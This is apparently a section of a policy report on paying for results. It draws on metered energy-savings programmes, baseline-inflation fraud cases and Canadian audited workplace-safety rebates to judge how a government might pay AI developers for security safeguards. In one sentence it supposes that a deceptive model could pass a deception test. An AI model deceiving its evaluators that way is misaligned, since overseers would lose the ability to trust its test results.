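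*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in maternity care in India. Some providers had contracts that paid for inputs, meaning the care they gave, and others had contracts that paid for outputs, meaning their patients' health. Both contracts reduced the rate of postpartum haemorrhage (severe bleeding after birth) by a similar amount, but the output payments were four times as large.

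Providers with different levels of training performed equally well under the input contracts. Those with advanced qualifications may have done better under the output contracts, though the evidence is tentative. This would fit Prendergast's theory, since freedom to choose a method is more useful to someone who knows which methods work. It would also be mildly encouraging for AI, where the people being paid are among the world's most skilled engineers.

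Neither trial found that paying for results improved them on average, and doing so cost less in Norway but more in India. Norway's saving came from a tender in which providers competed on price, and a government would find it harder to get a low price from the handful of leading AI developers. Neither trial tested a subsidy for a share of a company's spending, since the Norwegian agency paid for hours of help and the Indian contracts rewarded elements of care. The results are therefore better evidence on whether to pay for a safeguard or an outcome than on whether a tax credit would work. Bonuses did more good in a trial with home insulation contractors in Illinois, where inspectors can measure the results soon after the work.

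### Payment by results in Britain

Britain has used payment by results on a far larger scale, but has learned less from it. Public Finance's *Whitehall doesn't know how well Payment by Results is working, says NAO* (2015) reported at least 52 schemes worth £15 billion. They included the Troubled Families Programme and the Work Programme, which paid private companies and charities to find jobs for long-term unemployed people. The National Audit Office found that neither the Treasury nor the Cabinet Office monitored how well such schemes worked. According to Marrs (2015), in *Watchdog*, the audit office also warned that departments might be "reinventing the wheel" each time they designed a scheme.

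Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, said that payment-by-results contracts were "hard to get right" but that the additional risk and cost might be justified if they produced new solutions to intractable problems. Payment by results is most likely to succeed where the payer can measure results and attribute them to the provider's work, according to the summary of the office's conditions in Value Match's *National Audit Office Outcome Based Payment Schemes*. However, the National Audit Office's *Payment by Results* (2015), a review of earlier research, found no consensus on how to measure results.

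The Work Programme also shows how hard it is to stop providers from neglecting difficult cases. If a provider earns the same amount for placing a recently qualified accountant and someone with a serious disability, it has good reason to spend its time on the accountant. To prevent this, the programme sorted people into nine groups, mostly by benefit type, and paid more for the groups that seemed harder to place. But Carter and Whitworth (2015), cited by Hernæs, found that people within each group still differed widely, so providers could concentrate on the easiest people in every group.

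AI developers could do the same with their models. If the government paid a fixed amount for each model that passed an assessment, a developer might start with small, old models and never reach its most capable one, which is probably the most dangerous. Paying more for more difficult models would help only if the government could judge the difficulty. It would be simpler to pay only for the developer's most capable model, and only if its other models meet a minimum standard.

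### Which conditions AI safety meets

AI safety meets Prendergast's condition that the payee knows more than the payer about what works. The largest developers can also bear the risk of not getting paid. Both facts favour paying for results, and they matter most when a problem, such as preventing users from extracting dangerous information from a model, has several plausible solutions.

Only some safety work meets the condition that the measure should follow what the payer wants. An assessor can check many protections for model weights by inspecting them and trying to break in. Passing a test for deception is much weaker evidence, since a deceptive model could pass it too. In Baker's model, the angle between the score and the true value is probably small for a good security assessment and could be close to 90 degrees for a poor test of deception.

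AI safety more clearly fails to meet the other conditions. Serious harm is too rare and too dependent on luck to reveal much about a developer's care, and it is hard to attribute an improvement to the payment. Security, deception research and ordinary product development also compete for the same engineers and computing power, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect a strong reward for one task to damage the others in that situation.

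Paying for results therefore works best for safeguards that an assessor can test directly, with the payment set well below the full value of the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Grants or a subsidy are better suited to research that nobody can score yet, even though developers may relabel other work to qualify.

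## Do metered energy programs pay for real savings?

Utilities that pay for energy savings have an advantage over a government that pays for AI safety, because a meter measures how much gas or electricity a home has used. But it can't measure the baseline, which is how much the home would have used without the program. Most of the difficulty in these programs comes from estimating that baseline.

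### From deemed savings to metered savings

The older practice is to give each type of device a "deemed" saving, a figure fixed in advance. If a utility deems that a new furnace saves 150 therms of gas a year (about 4,400 kilowatt-hours), it pays the same rebate for every furnace, even one in a rarely heated holiday home. The utility only has to check that someone installed the furnace.

Deemed and predicted savings are often too high. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, cited studies finding that up to 30% of the homes in its earlier upgrade program saved no energy or used more afterwards. Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025), in *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization*, attribute such shortfalls partly to biased models and partly to poor work by contractors.

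In 2016, PG&E proposed paying for savings at the meter instead, and the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), approved the plan. In the design described in CPUC's *Disposition approving Advice Letter 3698-G-A/4813-E-A* (2016), PG&E would:

1. Record each home's energy use for 12 months before the work.
2. Adjust for the weather, so that a mild winter doesn't look like a saving.
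3. Record the home's use for 12 months after the work.
4. Add up the savings across all the homes a company had worked on, and pay a fixed rate per unit saved.

PG&E would pay companies that recruited households and arranged the work, such as lenders, thermostat sellers and contractors. The companies could choose any mix of insulation, new equipment and advice. PG&E would pay them in two installments, one and two years after the work. It first proposed rates of $0.80 per kilowatt-hour and $1.80 per therm, roughly four times the retail price of electricity and twice that of gas. CPUC staff asked PG&E to justify the rates, and PG&E agreed to reconsider them.

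California has since turned this approach into standing rules. Under the CPUC's *Rulebook for Programs and Projects Based on Normalized Metered Energy Consumption* (2025), a utility that pays a company to upgrade many similar buildings must base at least half of the payments, and ideally all of them, on metered savings. The utility can pay some of the money early if it corrects the total after a full year of readings.

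### A worked example

Suppose a home uses 1,000 therms in the year before the work and 850 in the year after, when the winter is milder. An analyst uses the first year's readings to estimate how much more gas the home burns on colder days, and calculates that without the work it would have used 980 therms in the second year's weather. The estimated saving is therefore 130 therms, compared with 150 before adjusting for the weather.

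Other things may also have changed, such as the price of gas. Over the same period, similar homes outside the program cut their weather-adjusted use by 4%. If this home had done the same without the work, it would have used about 941 therms, so the work saved only about 91.

| Method | Baseline (therms) | Saving (therms) | Payment at $1.80 per therm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter readings alone | 1,000 | 150 | $270 |
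| Adjusted for weather | 980 | 130 | $234 |
| Adjusted for weather and similar homes | 941 | 91 | $163 |

PG&E's plan based its main payment on the second method. The plan used a comparison group (similar homes outside the program) only for the savings PG&E reported to its regulator, the CPUC, and for a small additional payment. CPUC staff warned that this could make PG&E pay too much or too little.

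They also worried that PG&E would pay companies for luck. PG&E expected electricity savings of only 3% to 6%, which could be smaller than the margin of error for a company with few homes. Such a company could save nothing and still have positive measured savings about half the time. PG&E would pay it in those years, and in the others it would simply receive nothing. The current rules are meant to limit this problem by favouring programs whose expected savings are large enough to measure.

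#### Changes unrelated to the program

Energy use can also change because a tenant moves out, a business closes its server room or a pandemic empties an office. Energy analysts call these non-routine events. CPUC staff gave the example of a family whose child is about to leave for college. If the child's departure cut the home's use by 30 therms, the program caused only 61 therms of the 91-therm drop.

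In a large program, such events matter less because they happen in the comparison group too. An unusual office building may have no comparison group, so an analyst has to find each event and adjust for it separately. During the pandemic, some analysts used entry-card swipes and computer connections to estimate how many people were in a building. In *On their best performance* (2024), Torok, Rudolph and colleagues thought the results looked reasonable but expected this much uncertainty to be a problem in the long run. They also pointed out that if an unreported change happens while the work is under way, nobody can detect it from the meter.

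#### Free riders

A free rider is a participant who would have made the same change without the program. Suppose a family's furnace breaks and a company signs them up just before they buy a new one. Most homes in the comparison group still have working furnaces, so their 4% reduction is weak evidence of what this family would have done without the program. The CPUC's rules therefore state that a comparison group "does not determine net savings".

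If 30 out of 100 homes are free riders and each home saves 91 therms, the program causes only 6,370 of the 9,100 therms of savings it pays for. It therefore pays $2.57 for each therm of savings it causes, instead of $1.80. Companies also have a reason to look for free riders, because a family with a broken furnace is easy to persuade. CPUC staff considered this one of the greatest risks of PG&E's plan. PG&E promised to survey customers and expel companies that targeted free riders, but the staff noted that such targeting might be difficult to detect.

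#### Old equipment or the legal minimum

The savings also depend on what the family would have done about the broken furnace. Suppose the home would have used 900 therms with the least efficient new furnace that the law allows. Ignoring the comparison group, the family's new furnace saves 130 therms compared with the old one (an existing-conditions baseline) but only 50 compared with the legal minimum (a code baseline). The 130 figure is right if the family would have kept repairing the old furnace for years, but 50 is closer if they were about to replace it anyway.

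Neither baseline is right for everyone. Owners have little reason to replace old equipment they can keep repairing if the program uses a code baseline, but a program that uses an existing-conditions baseline pays for replacements that would have happened anyway. A CPUC decision quoted by Torok and colleagues called these concerns "two sides of the same coin".

California's metered programs use the existing-conditions baseline, but for buildings that need their own analysis, the state requires a deduction for equipment that was due for replacement. In this example, the deduction would be 80 therms. The company running such a project generally has to test the old equipment to show it still works. In an evaluation of these projects, about half seemed to have replaced equipment that owners would otherwise have kept, with less evidence of this for the other half.

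### Results in California

PG&E ran four metered programs between 2019 and 2021, three for homes and one for businesses. Torok and colleagues, who work for the CPUC and the consultancy that evaluated the programs, report the electricity savings for 2021.

| Program | Official claim (million kWh) | PG&E's recalculation | Evaluators' estimate | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeIntel | 1.99 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 6.7% |
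| Comfortable Home Rebates | 3.20 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 7.2% |
| Home Energy Rewards | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.0% |
| On-Bill Financing (businesses) | 10.21 | 13.77 | 8.60 | 7.0% |

PG&E made the official claims after a full year of readings, then had its contractor update the data and overhaul the methods. For the three home programs, the recalculated savings were between 16% and 59% of the original claims. Metered savings therefore depend heavily on the calculation method as well as the meter readings. A company whose pay depends on the result has good reason to argue for a method that shows larger savings. The CPUC now requires programs like these to choose their method before they start and apply it to every building.

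The evaluators' estimates for the home programs were almost identical to PG&E's new ones. This suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence that the baseline is right, because a poorly matched comparison group can bias both estimates in the same way.

The business program had only 392 customers, and their energy use varied much more. The evaluators' estimate was 38% lower than PG&E's, mainly because they put back two sites that PG&E had excluded. If two customers out of 392 can make this much difference, one unusual company could easily lead to the wrong conclusion in a program with ten AI developers.

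Still, two of the home programs reduced electricity use by about 7%, while recent conventional programs with similar services saved less than 1%. The evaluators think the companies may have been better at choosing homes and communicating with customers. This is consistent with the idea that companies find better ways to save energy when their pay depends on it, but the comparison isn't a fair test, since households volunteered for the programs and the 7% includes savings from free riders.

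The energy savings from Home Energy Rewards were too small to distinguish from zero. The program had planned to send contractors into homes but switched to small energy-saving devices because of the pandemic. A program that paid a preset amount for each device might never have detected how little the devices saved.

Metering also worked fairly well for larger buildings. Evaluators confirmed 71% of the savings that utilities officially claimed for 47 metered projects, compared with 59% for conventional projects with custom savings calculations. Many of the errors were database entry mistakes. But some utilities ignored reviewers' warnings, for instance about an overlooked on-site generator, and this inflated their claims.

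Others overstated how long the new equipment would last, and a year of meter readings can confirm only a year of savings. If a furnace saves 91 therms in its first year and the utility assumes it will last 20 years, the utility claims 1,820 therms. If the furnace lasts only ten years, half of those savings never happen. An SL3 certificate has the same weakness, because a developer can let its protections lapse after the assessor leaves.

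### A failed pilot in Oregon

Energy Trust of Oregon's *Residential Pay for Performance Pilot Evaluation Report* (2021) describes a less successful attempt. Energy Trust, which runs efficiency programs in the state, kept paying households the usual deemed rebates. From April 2019, it also offered a few contractors a bonus if their projects saved more than the deemed amount. It stopped the pilot at the end of 2020, a year earlier than planned.

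Energy Trust had difficulty finding enough usable homes. It wanted at least 65 projects from each contractor for a statistically valid comparison, but it had to exclude 56% of the heating contractor's first set of projects and 39% of those from a contractor that worked on whole houses. Most commonly, a home lacked a full year of earlier readings, often because the utility account had changed. Because the readings were only monthly, one missing reading could disqualify a home.

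Electricity savings fell short of the deemed amounts for both contractors. Gas savings exceeded them for the whole-house contractor, but that result comes from only 30 homes. Among 19 homes where the heating contractor installed ductless heat pumps, 47% used more electricity than before. Some of these families probably never had air conditioning before and started using the heat pumps for cooling. Others may have stopped burning wood.

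The bonus calculation also compared two savings estimates that used different baselines. The latest deemed estimate for these heat pumps assumed that some families would otherwise have bought an air conditioner, while the metered estimate used only their previous energy use as the baseline. A contractor could therefore install a heat pump perfectly and still lose its chance of a bonus.

Contractors had to wait 18 months or longer after their first job for their bonus, and none reported significant changes to the homes they targeted or the equipment they offered. They could follow their results online but rarely did. One said of the link between performance and pay that "because it is nebulous, I'm not super motivated". The pilot ended before anyone could respond to a first bonus, so it is weak evidence that bonuses don't work and better evidence that people largely ignore payments that are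 distant and hard to predict. Wyman, a program manager at Energy Trust, concluded that contractors were not yet ready for a program without guaranteed payments.

An AI developer has more analysts than a heating contractor and can afford to wait longer to be paid. But it may replace its leading model several times in 18 months, so a payment made that late would reward safeguards on a model that few people still use.

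### A bonus for airtight homes in Illinois

A randomised trial in Illinois produced much better results. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) considers such trials in theory the most accurate way to evaluate a single, well-defined change, because chance alone decides who gets it. Christensen and colleagues tested bonuses for contractors in a public program that upgrades poorer families' homes. The contractors already received a fixed payment for each type of work, and the trial added a bonus for finding and sealing gaps that let heated air escape.

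An inspector can measure these leaks with a blower door test. A large fan in the front doorway draws air out of the house until the pressure inside drops by a set amount. The leakier the house, the more air the fan has to move. Before the work starts, a formula sets the contractor's target for reducing the leakage, based on how leaky the house is.

Christensen and colleagues randomly assigned jobs to receive no bonus or a bonus of either $0.40 or $1.00 for each unit of leakage removed beyond the target. A contractor who reduced leakage by 1,500 units against a target of 1,000 would earn $200 at the lower rate or $500 at the higher one. Contractors took jobs from a queue, so they couldn't choose the easiest homes.

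The bonuses increased gas savings per job by 24%. Each dollar spent on bonuses produced between $5.39 and $14.53 in benefits to society. The best rate was around $0.40, so a larger bonus would not have been better value.

However, the program paid for reductions in air leakage, not for gas saved. Air leakage is a good leading indicator for this purpose because inspectors can measure it as soon as the work is finished, and it doesn't depend on the weather or on how many people live in the home. Christensen and colleagues then used gas bills to check that the homes really saved more energy. A government that pays for SL3 certificates could also base payment on inspections, but it couldn't check afterward whether the certified security reduced theft, because thefts of model weights are too rare.

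The trial also tested for the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, where workers neglect tasks that don't earn a bonus. Contractors made no more mistakes on unrewarded work such as furnace repairs, and they didn't do worse on other jobs that carried no bonus. Inspectors called them back less often to fix their air sealing. But inspectors enforced minimum standards for all the work throughout the trial, so the result supports combining a bonus with inspections and doesn't show that a bonus would be harmless without them.

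Contractors who had done the best work before the trial responded most strongly to the bonuses. If AI developers behaved similarly, a bonus for additional security would lead to the most improvement at developers that were already good at it. The least secure developers might still need a minimum standard.

### How to inflate a baseline

Participants can also manipulate the baseline. In demand response programs, a grid operator pays large customers to use less electricity when demand is high. It compares their actual use with their normal use, so a customer that makes its normal use look higher than it is can earn money without cutting back.

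A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, inflated its baseline in 2007, according to *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees America's wholesale electricity markets. The mill's own generator usually supplied almost all of its power. During the five days when New England's grid operator measured the baseline, the mill turned the generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought electricity from the grid instead. It then returned the generator to normal and claimed the difference as a reduction.

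The baseline stayed the same as long as the operator accepted the mill's daily offer to reduce its electricity use. So for over six months, the mill offered reductions every working day at close to the lowest price allowed, and the operator almost always accepted. Electricity customers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and the mill received $2.8 million of that. The extra electricity used to inflate the baseline had cost only $120,000.

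The mill neither admitted nor denied fraud, but it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.8 million. Because the mill had gone bankrupt, FERC accepted about $3 million in total, just $200,000 more than the mill had received from the scheme. The settlement came five years after the investigation began.

FERC alleged that another company, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, had, like the Rumford mill, turned down its own generators during the baseline period. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists penalties of $5 million for Lincoln, $7.5 million for a consulting firm and $1.25 million for the firm's managing member, who had proposed the plan to the Rumford mill. FERC acknowledged in the Rumford case that "even rigorous measurement and verification programs may not stop deceptive conduct".

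In a much larger case, the savings may have been real, but FERC says the seller did not cause them. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. According to Utility Dive, FERC says the company bought sales data from retailers such as Home Depot and Walmart, calculated how much electricity customers would save by using the efficient products they had bought, and sold those savings to grid operators as if it had caused them. If FERC is right, grid operators paid for savings from products that shoppers would have bought anyway.

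American Efficient denies breaking the law and says PJM, the grid operator that paid most of the money, reviewed and approved its participation more than 30 times in ten years. La Tribune's *American-Style Electricity Savings* (2026) reported that the company's lawyers had asked the White House to overturn the decision. If the company doesn't pay the penalty within 60 days, FERC must seek it in federal court, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion for Alleged Capacity Market Fraud* (2026). PJM paid for these savings for years before anyone settled whether the company had caused them.

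An AI developer could also manipulate its baseline if the government paid for improvements in security. Before the first assessment, it might exempt more staff from access controls or postpone a planned upgrade, then reverse those decisions afterwards and collect a payment. This would be worse than what the paper mill did, because thieves would have a better chance of stealing the model weights in the meantime.

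Paying for improvement gives developers a reason to start from a low level. Paying only for a fixed level such as SL3 removes that incentive, but it also rewards free riders, meaning developers that had already reached SL3 or were about to. Energy programs face a similar choice between measuring savings against existing conditions and measuring them against the legal minimum.

### What each additional certificate would cost

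Suppose ten developers reach SL3 and the government pays each of them $50 million. If seven would have reached it anyway, the government spends $500 million for three additional certificates, or about $167 million each. In general, if the government pays *P* per certificate and a share *s* of the recipients would have qualified anyway, each additional certificate costs

*P* / (1 − *s*).

The cost of each additional certificate depends heavily on the baseline when most recipients are free riders. If six of the ten developers would have complied anyway, each additional certificate costs $125 million. If eight would have, it costs $250 million, and if nine would have, it costs $500 million. If the payer estimates seven and the true number is nine, the real price is three times the estimate.

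Whether $167 million is too much depends on how much harm each certificate prevents. In the earlier example, SL3 reduced the expected damage by $400 million and cost a developer $125 million to reach, so society would still benefit. The $350 million paid to the seven free riders moves from taxpayers to the companies' shareholders, so it isn't lost to society. But the government has to raise that money through taxes or take it from other programs, and it may not want to pay some of the world's most valuable companies for work they were going to do anyway.

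### Finding a comparison group among so few developers

Oregon wanted at least 65 homes before it would calculate a contractor's savings. There may be only ten AI developers worth paying, and Khan counts roughly five at the frontier. Developers also differ from one another much more than houses do.

A lottery among developers would not reveal much about whether the payment works. Suppose the payment has no effect and seven out of ten developers will reach SL3 regardless. If the government randomly offers the payment to five of the ten, there is a one in 12 chance that all five are among the seven. The payment would then look highly effective, because every developer offered it would reach SL3, compared with only two of the other five.

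The government could instead randomise within companies, as the Illinois trial did by assigning bonuses to individual jobs rather than to contractors. If ten developers each had eight data centers, the government could offer payments for 40 of the 80, chosen at random, and compare how many paid and unpaid sites passed an assessment. This would work best for protections that developers install separately at each site. If a developer improved its software everywhere, the unpaid sites would improve too, and the payment would appear to have no effect. The government also couldn't compare thefts between the two groups, because thieves would choose the weakest site that held the weights.

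The government could also offer the payment to half the developers a year before the rest, and use the second half as the comparison group for that year. But the second half might postpone security work until they could be paid for it, which would make the payment look more effective than it was. If the government promised to pay for certificates earned during the wait, these developers would have no reason to delay, but they would no longer be an unpaid comparison group.

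Cloud providers and chip designers outside the program could also provide a rough comparison, since they hold valuable secrets and face some of the same attackers. The government could assume that, without the payment, AI developers' security would have improved about as much as these companies' security did over the same period. This estimate would serve the same purpose as the 4% reduction in the gas example. It would capture general trends such as cheaper security tools, but not pressures specific to AI, such as a new law or a theft that frightened every developer. Like the comparison groups in California, it would also fail to identify free riders.

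To find the free riders, the government would probably have to check each developer individually. Before announcing the program, it could ask for security budgets, engineering plans and customer contracts. If a developer's plans already committed it to SL3 by a certain date, the government could pay it only for reaching SL3 earlier or exceeding it. This check is similar to California's test of whether an old furnace still works. It would be most reliable the first time, because developers that expected another program would have reason to keep their plans vague.

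A simpler approach is to pay for a level that almost nobody would reach otherwise. If customers already push most developers to SL3, the government could offer $100 million to each developer that reached SL4. Suppose four developers did so, and none would have without the payment. Each additional certificate would then cost $100 million, less than the $167 million for SL3, and would mean stronger protection. The government would still have to judge how many developers were already heading for SL4, but it would be less likely to pay for certificates it could have had for free.

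## Do rebates for audited workplace safety systems reduce injuries?

Canada has the closest working precedent for a rebate on audited safeguards. Most provinces offer a Certificate of Recognition (COR) to employers whose health and safety management system passes an audit. Certified employers can often get back part of their premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers people injured at work. Certified firms have fewer injuries that keep people off work, but it is less clear that certification causes the difference, and nobody has measured the rebate's separate effect.

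### The audit

The program began in Alberta's construction industry in the 1990s. The Government of Alberta's *Partnerships in Injury Reduction* lists nine components an employer's system must have, including hazard assessment, worker training, inspections and incident investigation. Auditors typically read documents, interview staff and watch people work. An employer in Alberta needs 80% overall and at least 50% on each component to pass.

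Certifying partners, which are mostly industry safety associations, train employers, certify auditors, review audits and co-sign certificates. An Alberta certificate lasts three years. An outside auditor does the first audit, the employer audits itself in each of the next two years, and an outside auditor returns for the renewal. Employers with ten or fewer workers can instead assess themselves and send the result to their certifying partner for review. The employer usually pays for the outside audit, as under the *COR Terms of Participation* (2022) of go2HR, a certifying partner in British Columbia.

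### Two ways to pay

Under *Incentives*, the rules of British Columbia's compensation agency, WorkSafeBC, an employer gets back a flat 10% of its base premium for each year it holds the certificate. An employer with a payroll of C$5 million and a base rate of C$4 per C$100 of payroll would pay a premium of C$200,000 and get back C$20,000. An employer receives nothing if it was convicted or fined for a safety violation in the previous year, and the agency postpones its decision on the rebate while it investigates an incident.

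Alberta pays up to 20%, but the certificate alone earns much less. According to WCB-Alberta's *Partnerships in Injury Reduction (PIR)*, the province's compensation board applies whichever of these rules gives the employer the largest refund:

- The certificate earns 10% in the first year and 5% in each later year.
- Lower claim costs earn 1% for each 1% improvement on the employer's own record, up to 20%.
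- Claim costs well below the industry average for two years in a row earn between 10% and 20%.

In Alberta, a long-certified employer with the same C$200,000 premium would receive C$10,000 for its certificate, or C$30,000 if it also cut its claim costs by 15%. British Columbia pays for a passed assessment, while Alberta's larger refunds also depend on claim costs, which are closer to an outcome. WCB-Alberta's *Refunds by year* (2026) forecasts refunds of C$106.5 million for 2025, or about C$10,400 for each of the 10,212 certificate holders.

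Employers have reasons besides the refund to get certified. Large construction and oil companies require the certificate from contractors that bid for work. The studies below compare certified firms with uncertified ones, so they measure the combined effect of the audit, the refund and access to contracts.

### Injuries before and after certification

Christopher McLeod's group at the University of British Columbia did almost all the evaluations, with funding from the bodies that run the programs. The group pairs each certified firm with uncertified firms of similar size in the same industry, then compares how injury rates changed in the certified and uncertified firms (difference-in-differences).

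Suppose injuries per 100 workers fell 31% at certified firms, from 4 to 2.75, and 20% at similar uncertified firms, from 4 to 3.2. The certified firms' new rate is 0.69 of their old one, and the uncertified firms' is 0.80. Dividing 0.69 by 0.80 gives a rate ratio of 0.86, so certified firms had 14% fewer injuries than they would have had if their rate had also fallen 20%.

*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) found this ratio for lost-time injuries in Alberta, meaning those that keep someone off work beyond the day of the accident. For British Columbia, *The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (McLeod, 2019) describes the matched firms, and a ConstructConnect article sponsored by the construction industry's certifying partner gives the size of the effects. The Ontario results come from *Does having a certified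 occupational health and safety management system* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026).

| Province and years | Certified firms / comparison firms | Injuries that kept people off work | Severe injuries | Wider or milder categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 2001–2015 | 14,377 / 11,338 | 14% lower | Not reported | All disabling injuries: 3% lower |
| British Columbia, 2003–2016 | 5,224 / 4,334 | 12% lower (includes deaths) | 11% lower | Injuries needing only health care: no reduction |
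| Ontario, 2009–2020 | 346 / 310 | 28% lower | 20% lower | Injuries without lost time: no change |

British Columbia and Alberta got similar results despite different payment rules. This suggests that Alberta's reward for lower claim costs added little, although the provinces differ in many other ways.

Small firms benefited less. In Alberta, firms with fewer than 20 workers had 9% fewer lost-time injuries after certification but no fewer disabling injuries. The self-assessed certificate for small employers had little or no effect on either kind of injury. In Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction. Certification also made no difference in Alberta's oil and gas industry, possibly because the comparison firms held international safety certificates instead.

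Ontario has since introduced a second program, which pays rebates as firms complete individual safety topics. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms for up to four years. Lost-time injuries fell by 9% to 11% relative to similar firms when COVID-19 claims were excluded, but there was no clear effect when they were included. The program began just before the pandemic, so a payer that based rewards on total injuries would have rewarded firms largely for being less exposed to the virus.

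### Fewer injuries or fewer days off

Alberta counts an injury as disabling if the worker loses time or needs modified duties. If a roofer breaks a wrist and the employer has them answer phones for six weeks, the injury is disabling but not lost-time. If certified firms give injured workers modified duties more often, their lost-time injuries will fall even though just as many people get hurt.

McLeod and colleagues think this relabelling explains some of the 14% fall. The evidence for it is strongest in the early years. Between 2001 and 2005, certified firms had 12% fewer lost-time injuries than expected but 47% more injuries that led only to modified duties, and their total disabling injuries rose by 4%. Between 2011 and 2015, lost-time injuries were 21% lower than expected, modified-duty injuries were about the same, and the total was 13% lower, so the later improvement doesn't look like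 relabelling.

Modified duties save the insurer money, and injured workers often recover well while doing lighter work. But modified duties don't prevent injuries, and firms can overuse them. *A Tale of Two WCB Accounts*, from Alberta's trucking association (AMTA), itself a certifying partner, describes a model company with several injured workers. One turned down modified duties and used two weeks of vacation to recover. The company recorded no lost-time claims and earned the maximum premium discount, and a certificate would have added a C$3,480 refund.

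Relabelling probably can't explain everything in the other provinces either. Imagine a group of Ontario firms that would have had 100 lost-time injuries and 300 others without certification. If certification only moved 28 injuries from the first group to the second, the second would grow by 9%. Macpherson and McLeod's estimate of no change has a margin of error of about 8%, which just rules out a 9% rise. With 400 other injuries instead of 300, the rise would be 7%, which the estimate doesn't rule out. The 20% fall in severe injuries is better evidence, because it is hard to give light duties to someone who is badly hurt. In the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016), McLeod suggests that certified firms are better at controlling the risks that cause serious injuries than those that cause minor ones.

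The choice of measure can still make the program look much better than it is. In the example with 300 other injuries, a 28% fall in lost-time injuries reduces total injuries by only 7%. Ontario's certifying body announced the result as *28% safer workplaces with COR®* and called certification a "guaranteed way" to make a workplace safer. All these figures also depend on reported injuries, and *The Validity of Alberta Safety Statistics* (Barnetson, 2012) found that Alberta's official rates miss a significant number of injuries.

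### Selecting safe firms or making firms safer

Certified firms can have fewer injuries for two reasons. Preparing for the audit may make them fix hazards, or firms that were already safe or about to become so may be more likely to get certified. Either way, the certificate helps a builder choose a safer contractor, but a government that pays to reduce injuries benefits only if certification makes firms safer.

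Difference-in-differences controls for any safety advantage that certified firms had all along, but not for one that appears around the time they apply. Suppose a firm hires a new safety director, who installs machine guards and also applies for the certificate. Injuries fall after certification, but the guards would have reduced them anyway. McLeod and colleagues say they can't rule this out and caution against inferring that certification caused the reduction. Macpherson and McLeod give a similar warning about construction firms in Ontario. In an interview with ConstructConnect, McLeod was less guarded, saying that the certificate leads to safer workplaces "in most contexts".

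The Alberta results suggest that selection matters. Before matching, certification seemed to reduce lost-time injuries by 21%. The estimate fell to 14% after matching on a few basic characteristics, and might fall further with better data on the firms. Before certification, the certified firms also had 58% more modified-duty injuries than their matched counterparts, so they were probably already handling injuries differently.

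American evidence is more encouraging. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, an international standard for safety management. It found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced cases by a further 20%. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%, whereas relabelling would have increased them. But *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared Korean workplaces certified to the standard's successor with similar uncertified ones and found no significant difference in injuries or deaths. Its data came from a single survey, so it couldn't follow the workplaces over time.

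None of these studies assigned certificates or rebates at random, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction the certificate caused, and therefore how much it costs to prevent each injury. Suppose a firm would have three lost-time injuries a year without the certificate. A 14% reduction prevents 0.42 of them, so the average Alberta refund of C$10,400 works out to about C$25,000 per injury prevented. If half of the reduction would have happened anyway, the cost is about C$50,000. The compensation board recovers some of this because it pays fewer claims.

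Certificates can also fail to identify safe firms. In 2010, Alberta's auditor general found that half of the employers that persistently broke safety law held a valid certificate, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Employment minister mulls release of Alberta employers safety records*. Certified firms tend to be larger and in more dangerous industries, which may explain part of this. But the province was still giving refunds for good safety management to firms that repeatedly failed to meet the legal minimum.

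### Which audits predict injuries

Audit scores were a useful guide to injuries only when someone other than the employer did the scoring. Employers assess themselves for Alberta's small-employer certificate. Almost half of these audits resulted in a perfect score, and the scores had no relationship with injury rates. For the regular certificate, firms that scored between 80% and 84% had 43% more lost-time injuries than firms that scored 100%, though the plausible range for this difference is 6% to 93%.

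McLeod found the same pattern among construction firms in British Columbia. External audit scores strongly predicted injury rates, while internal audit scores were much weaker predictors. This is a problem for both provinces' refunds, because a firm can keep its certificate through internal audits in two years out of three.

Some parts of the audit were also far more informative about injuries than others. Firms with the lowest scores for investigating and reporting incidents had 53% more serious injuries, and those with the lowest scores for assessing hazards had 28% more. Low scores for company rules or written safe work practices made almost no difference. An audit that weighted every element equally would let a firm offset a low score for investigations with a high score for rules.

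### What carries over to AI

A government that pays AI developers for certified safeguards should have outside assessors check them every year, and should be suspicious if nearly every developer gets full marks. It should also track incidents closely related to the kind it pays developers to reduce. For example, if it pays for fewer thefts of complete model weights, it should check whether thefts of partial weights or training methods have increased.

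The certificate's effect in Alberta was largest in manufacturing, where lost-time injuries fell by 25%, compared with 9% in construction. McLeod and colleagues think this is because factories change less from month to month than construction sites do, so an audit better reflects conditions during the rest of the year. AI developers are closer to construction sites in this respect because they keep changing their systems.

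The size of the reward also limits how strict the standard can be. A WorkSafeBC director told ConstructConnect that if certification became too burdensome, the rebate would be too small to persuade employers to take part. Canadian rebates are small because they pay for ordinary good management. A government that wanted AI developers to withstand attacks by criminal gangs would have to offer far more.

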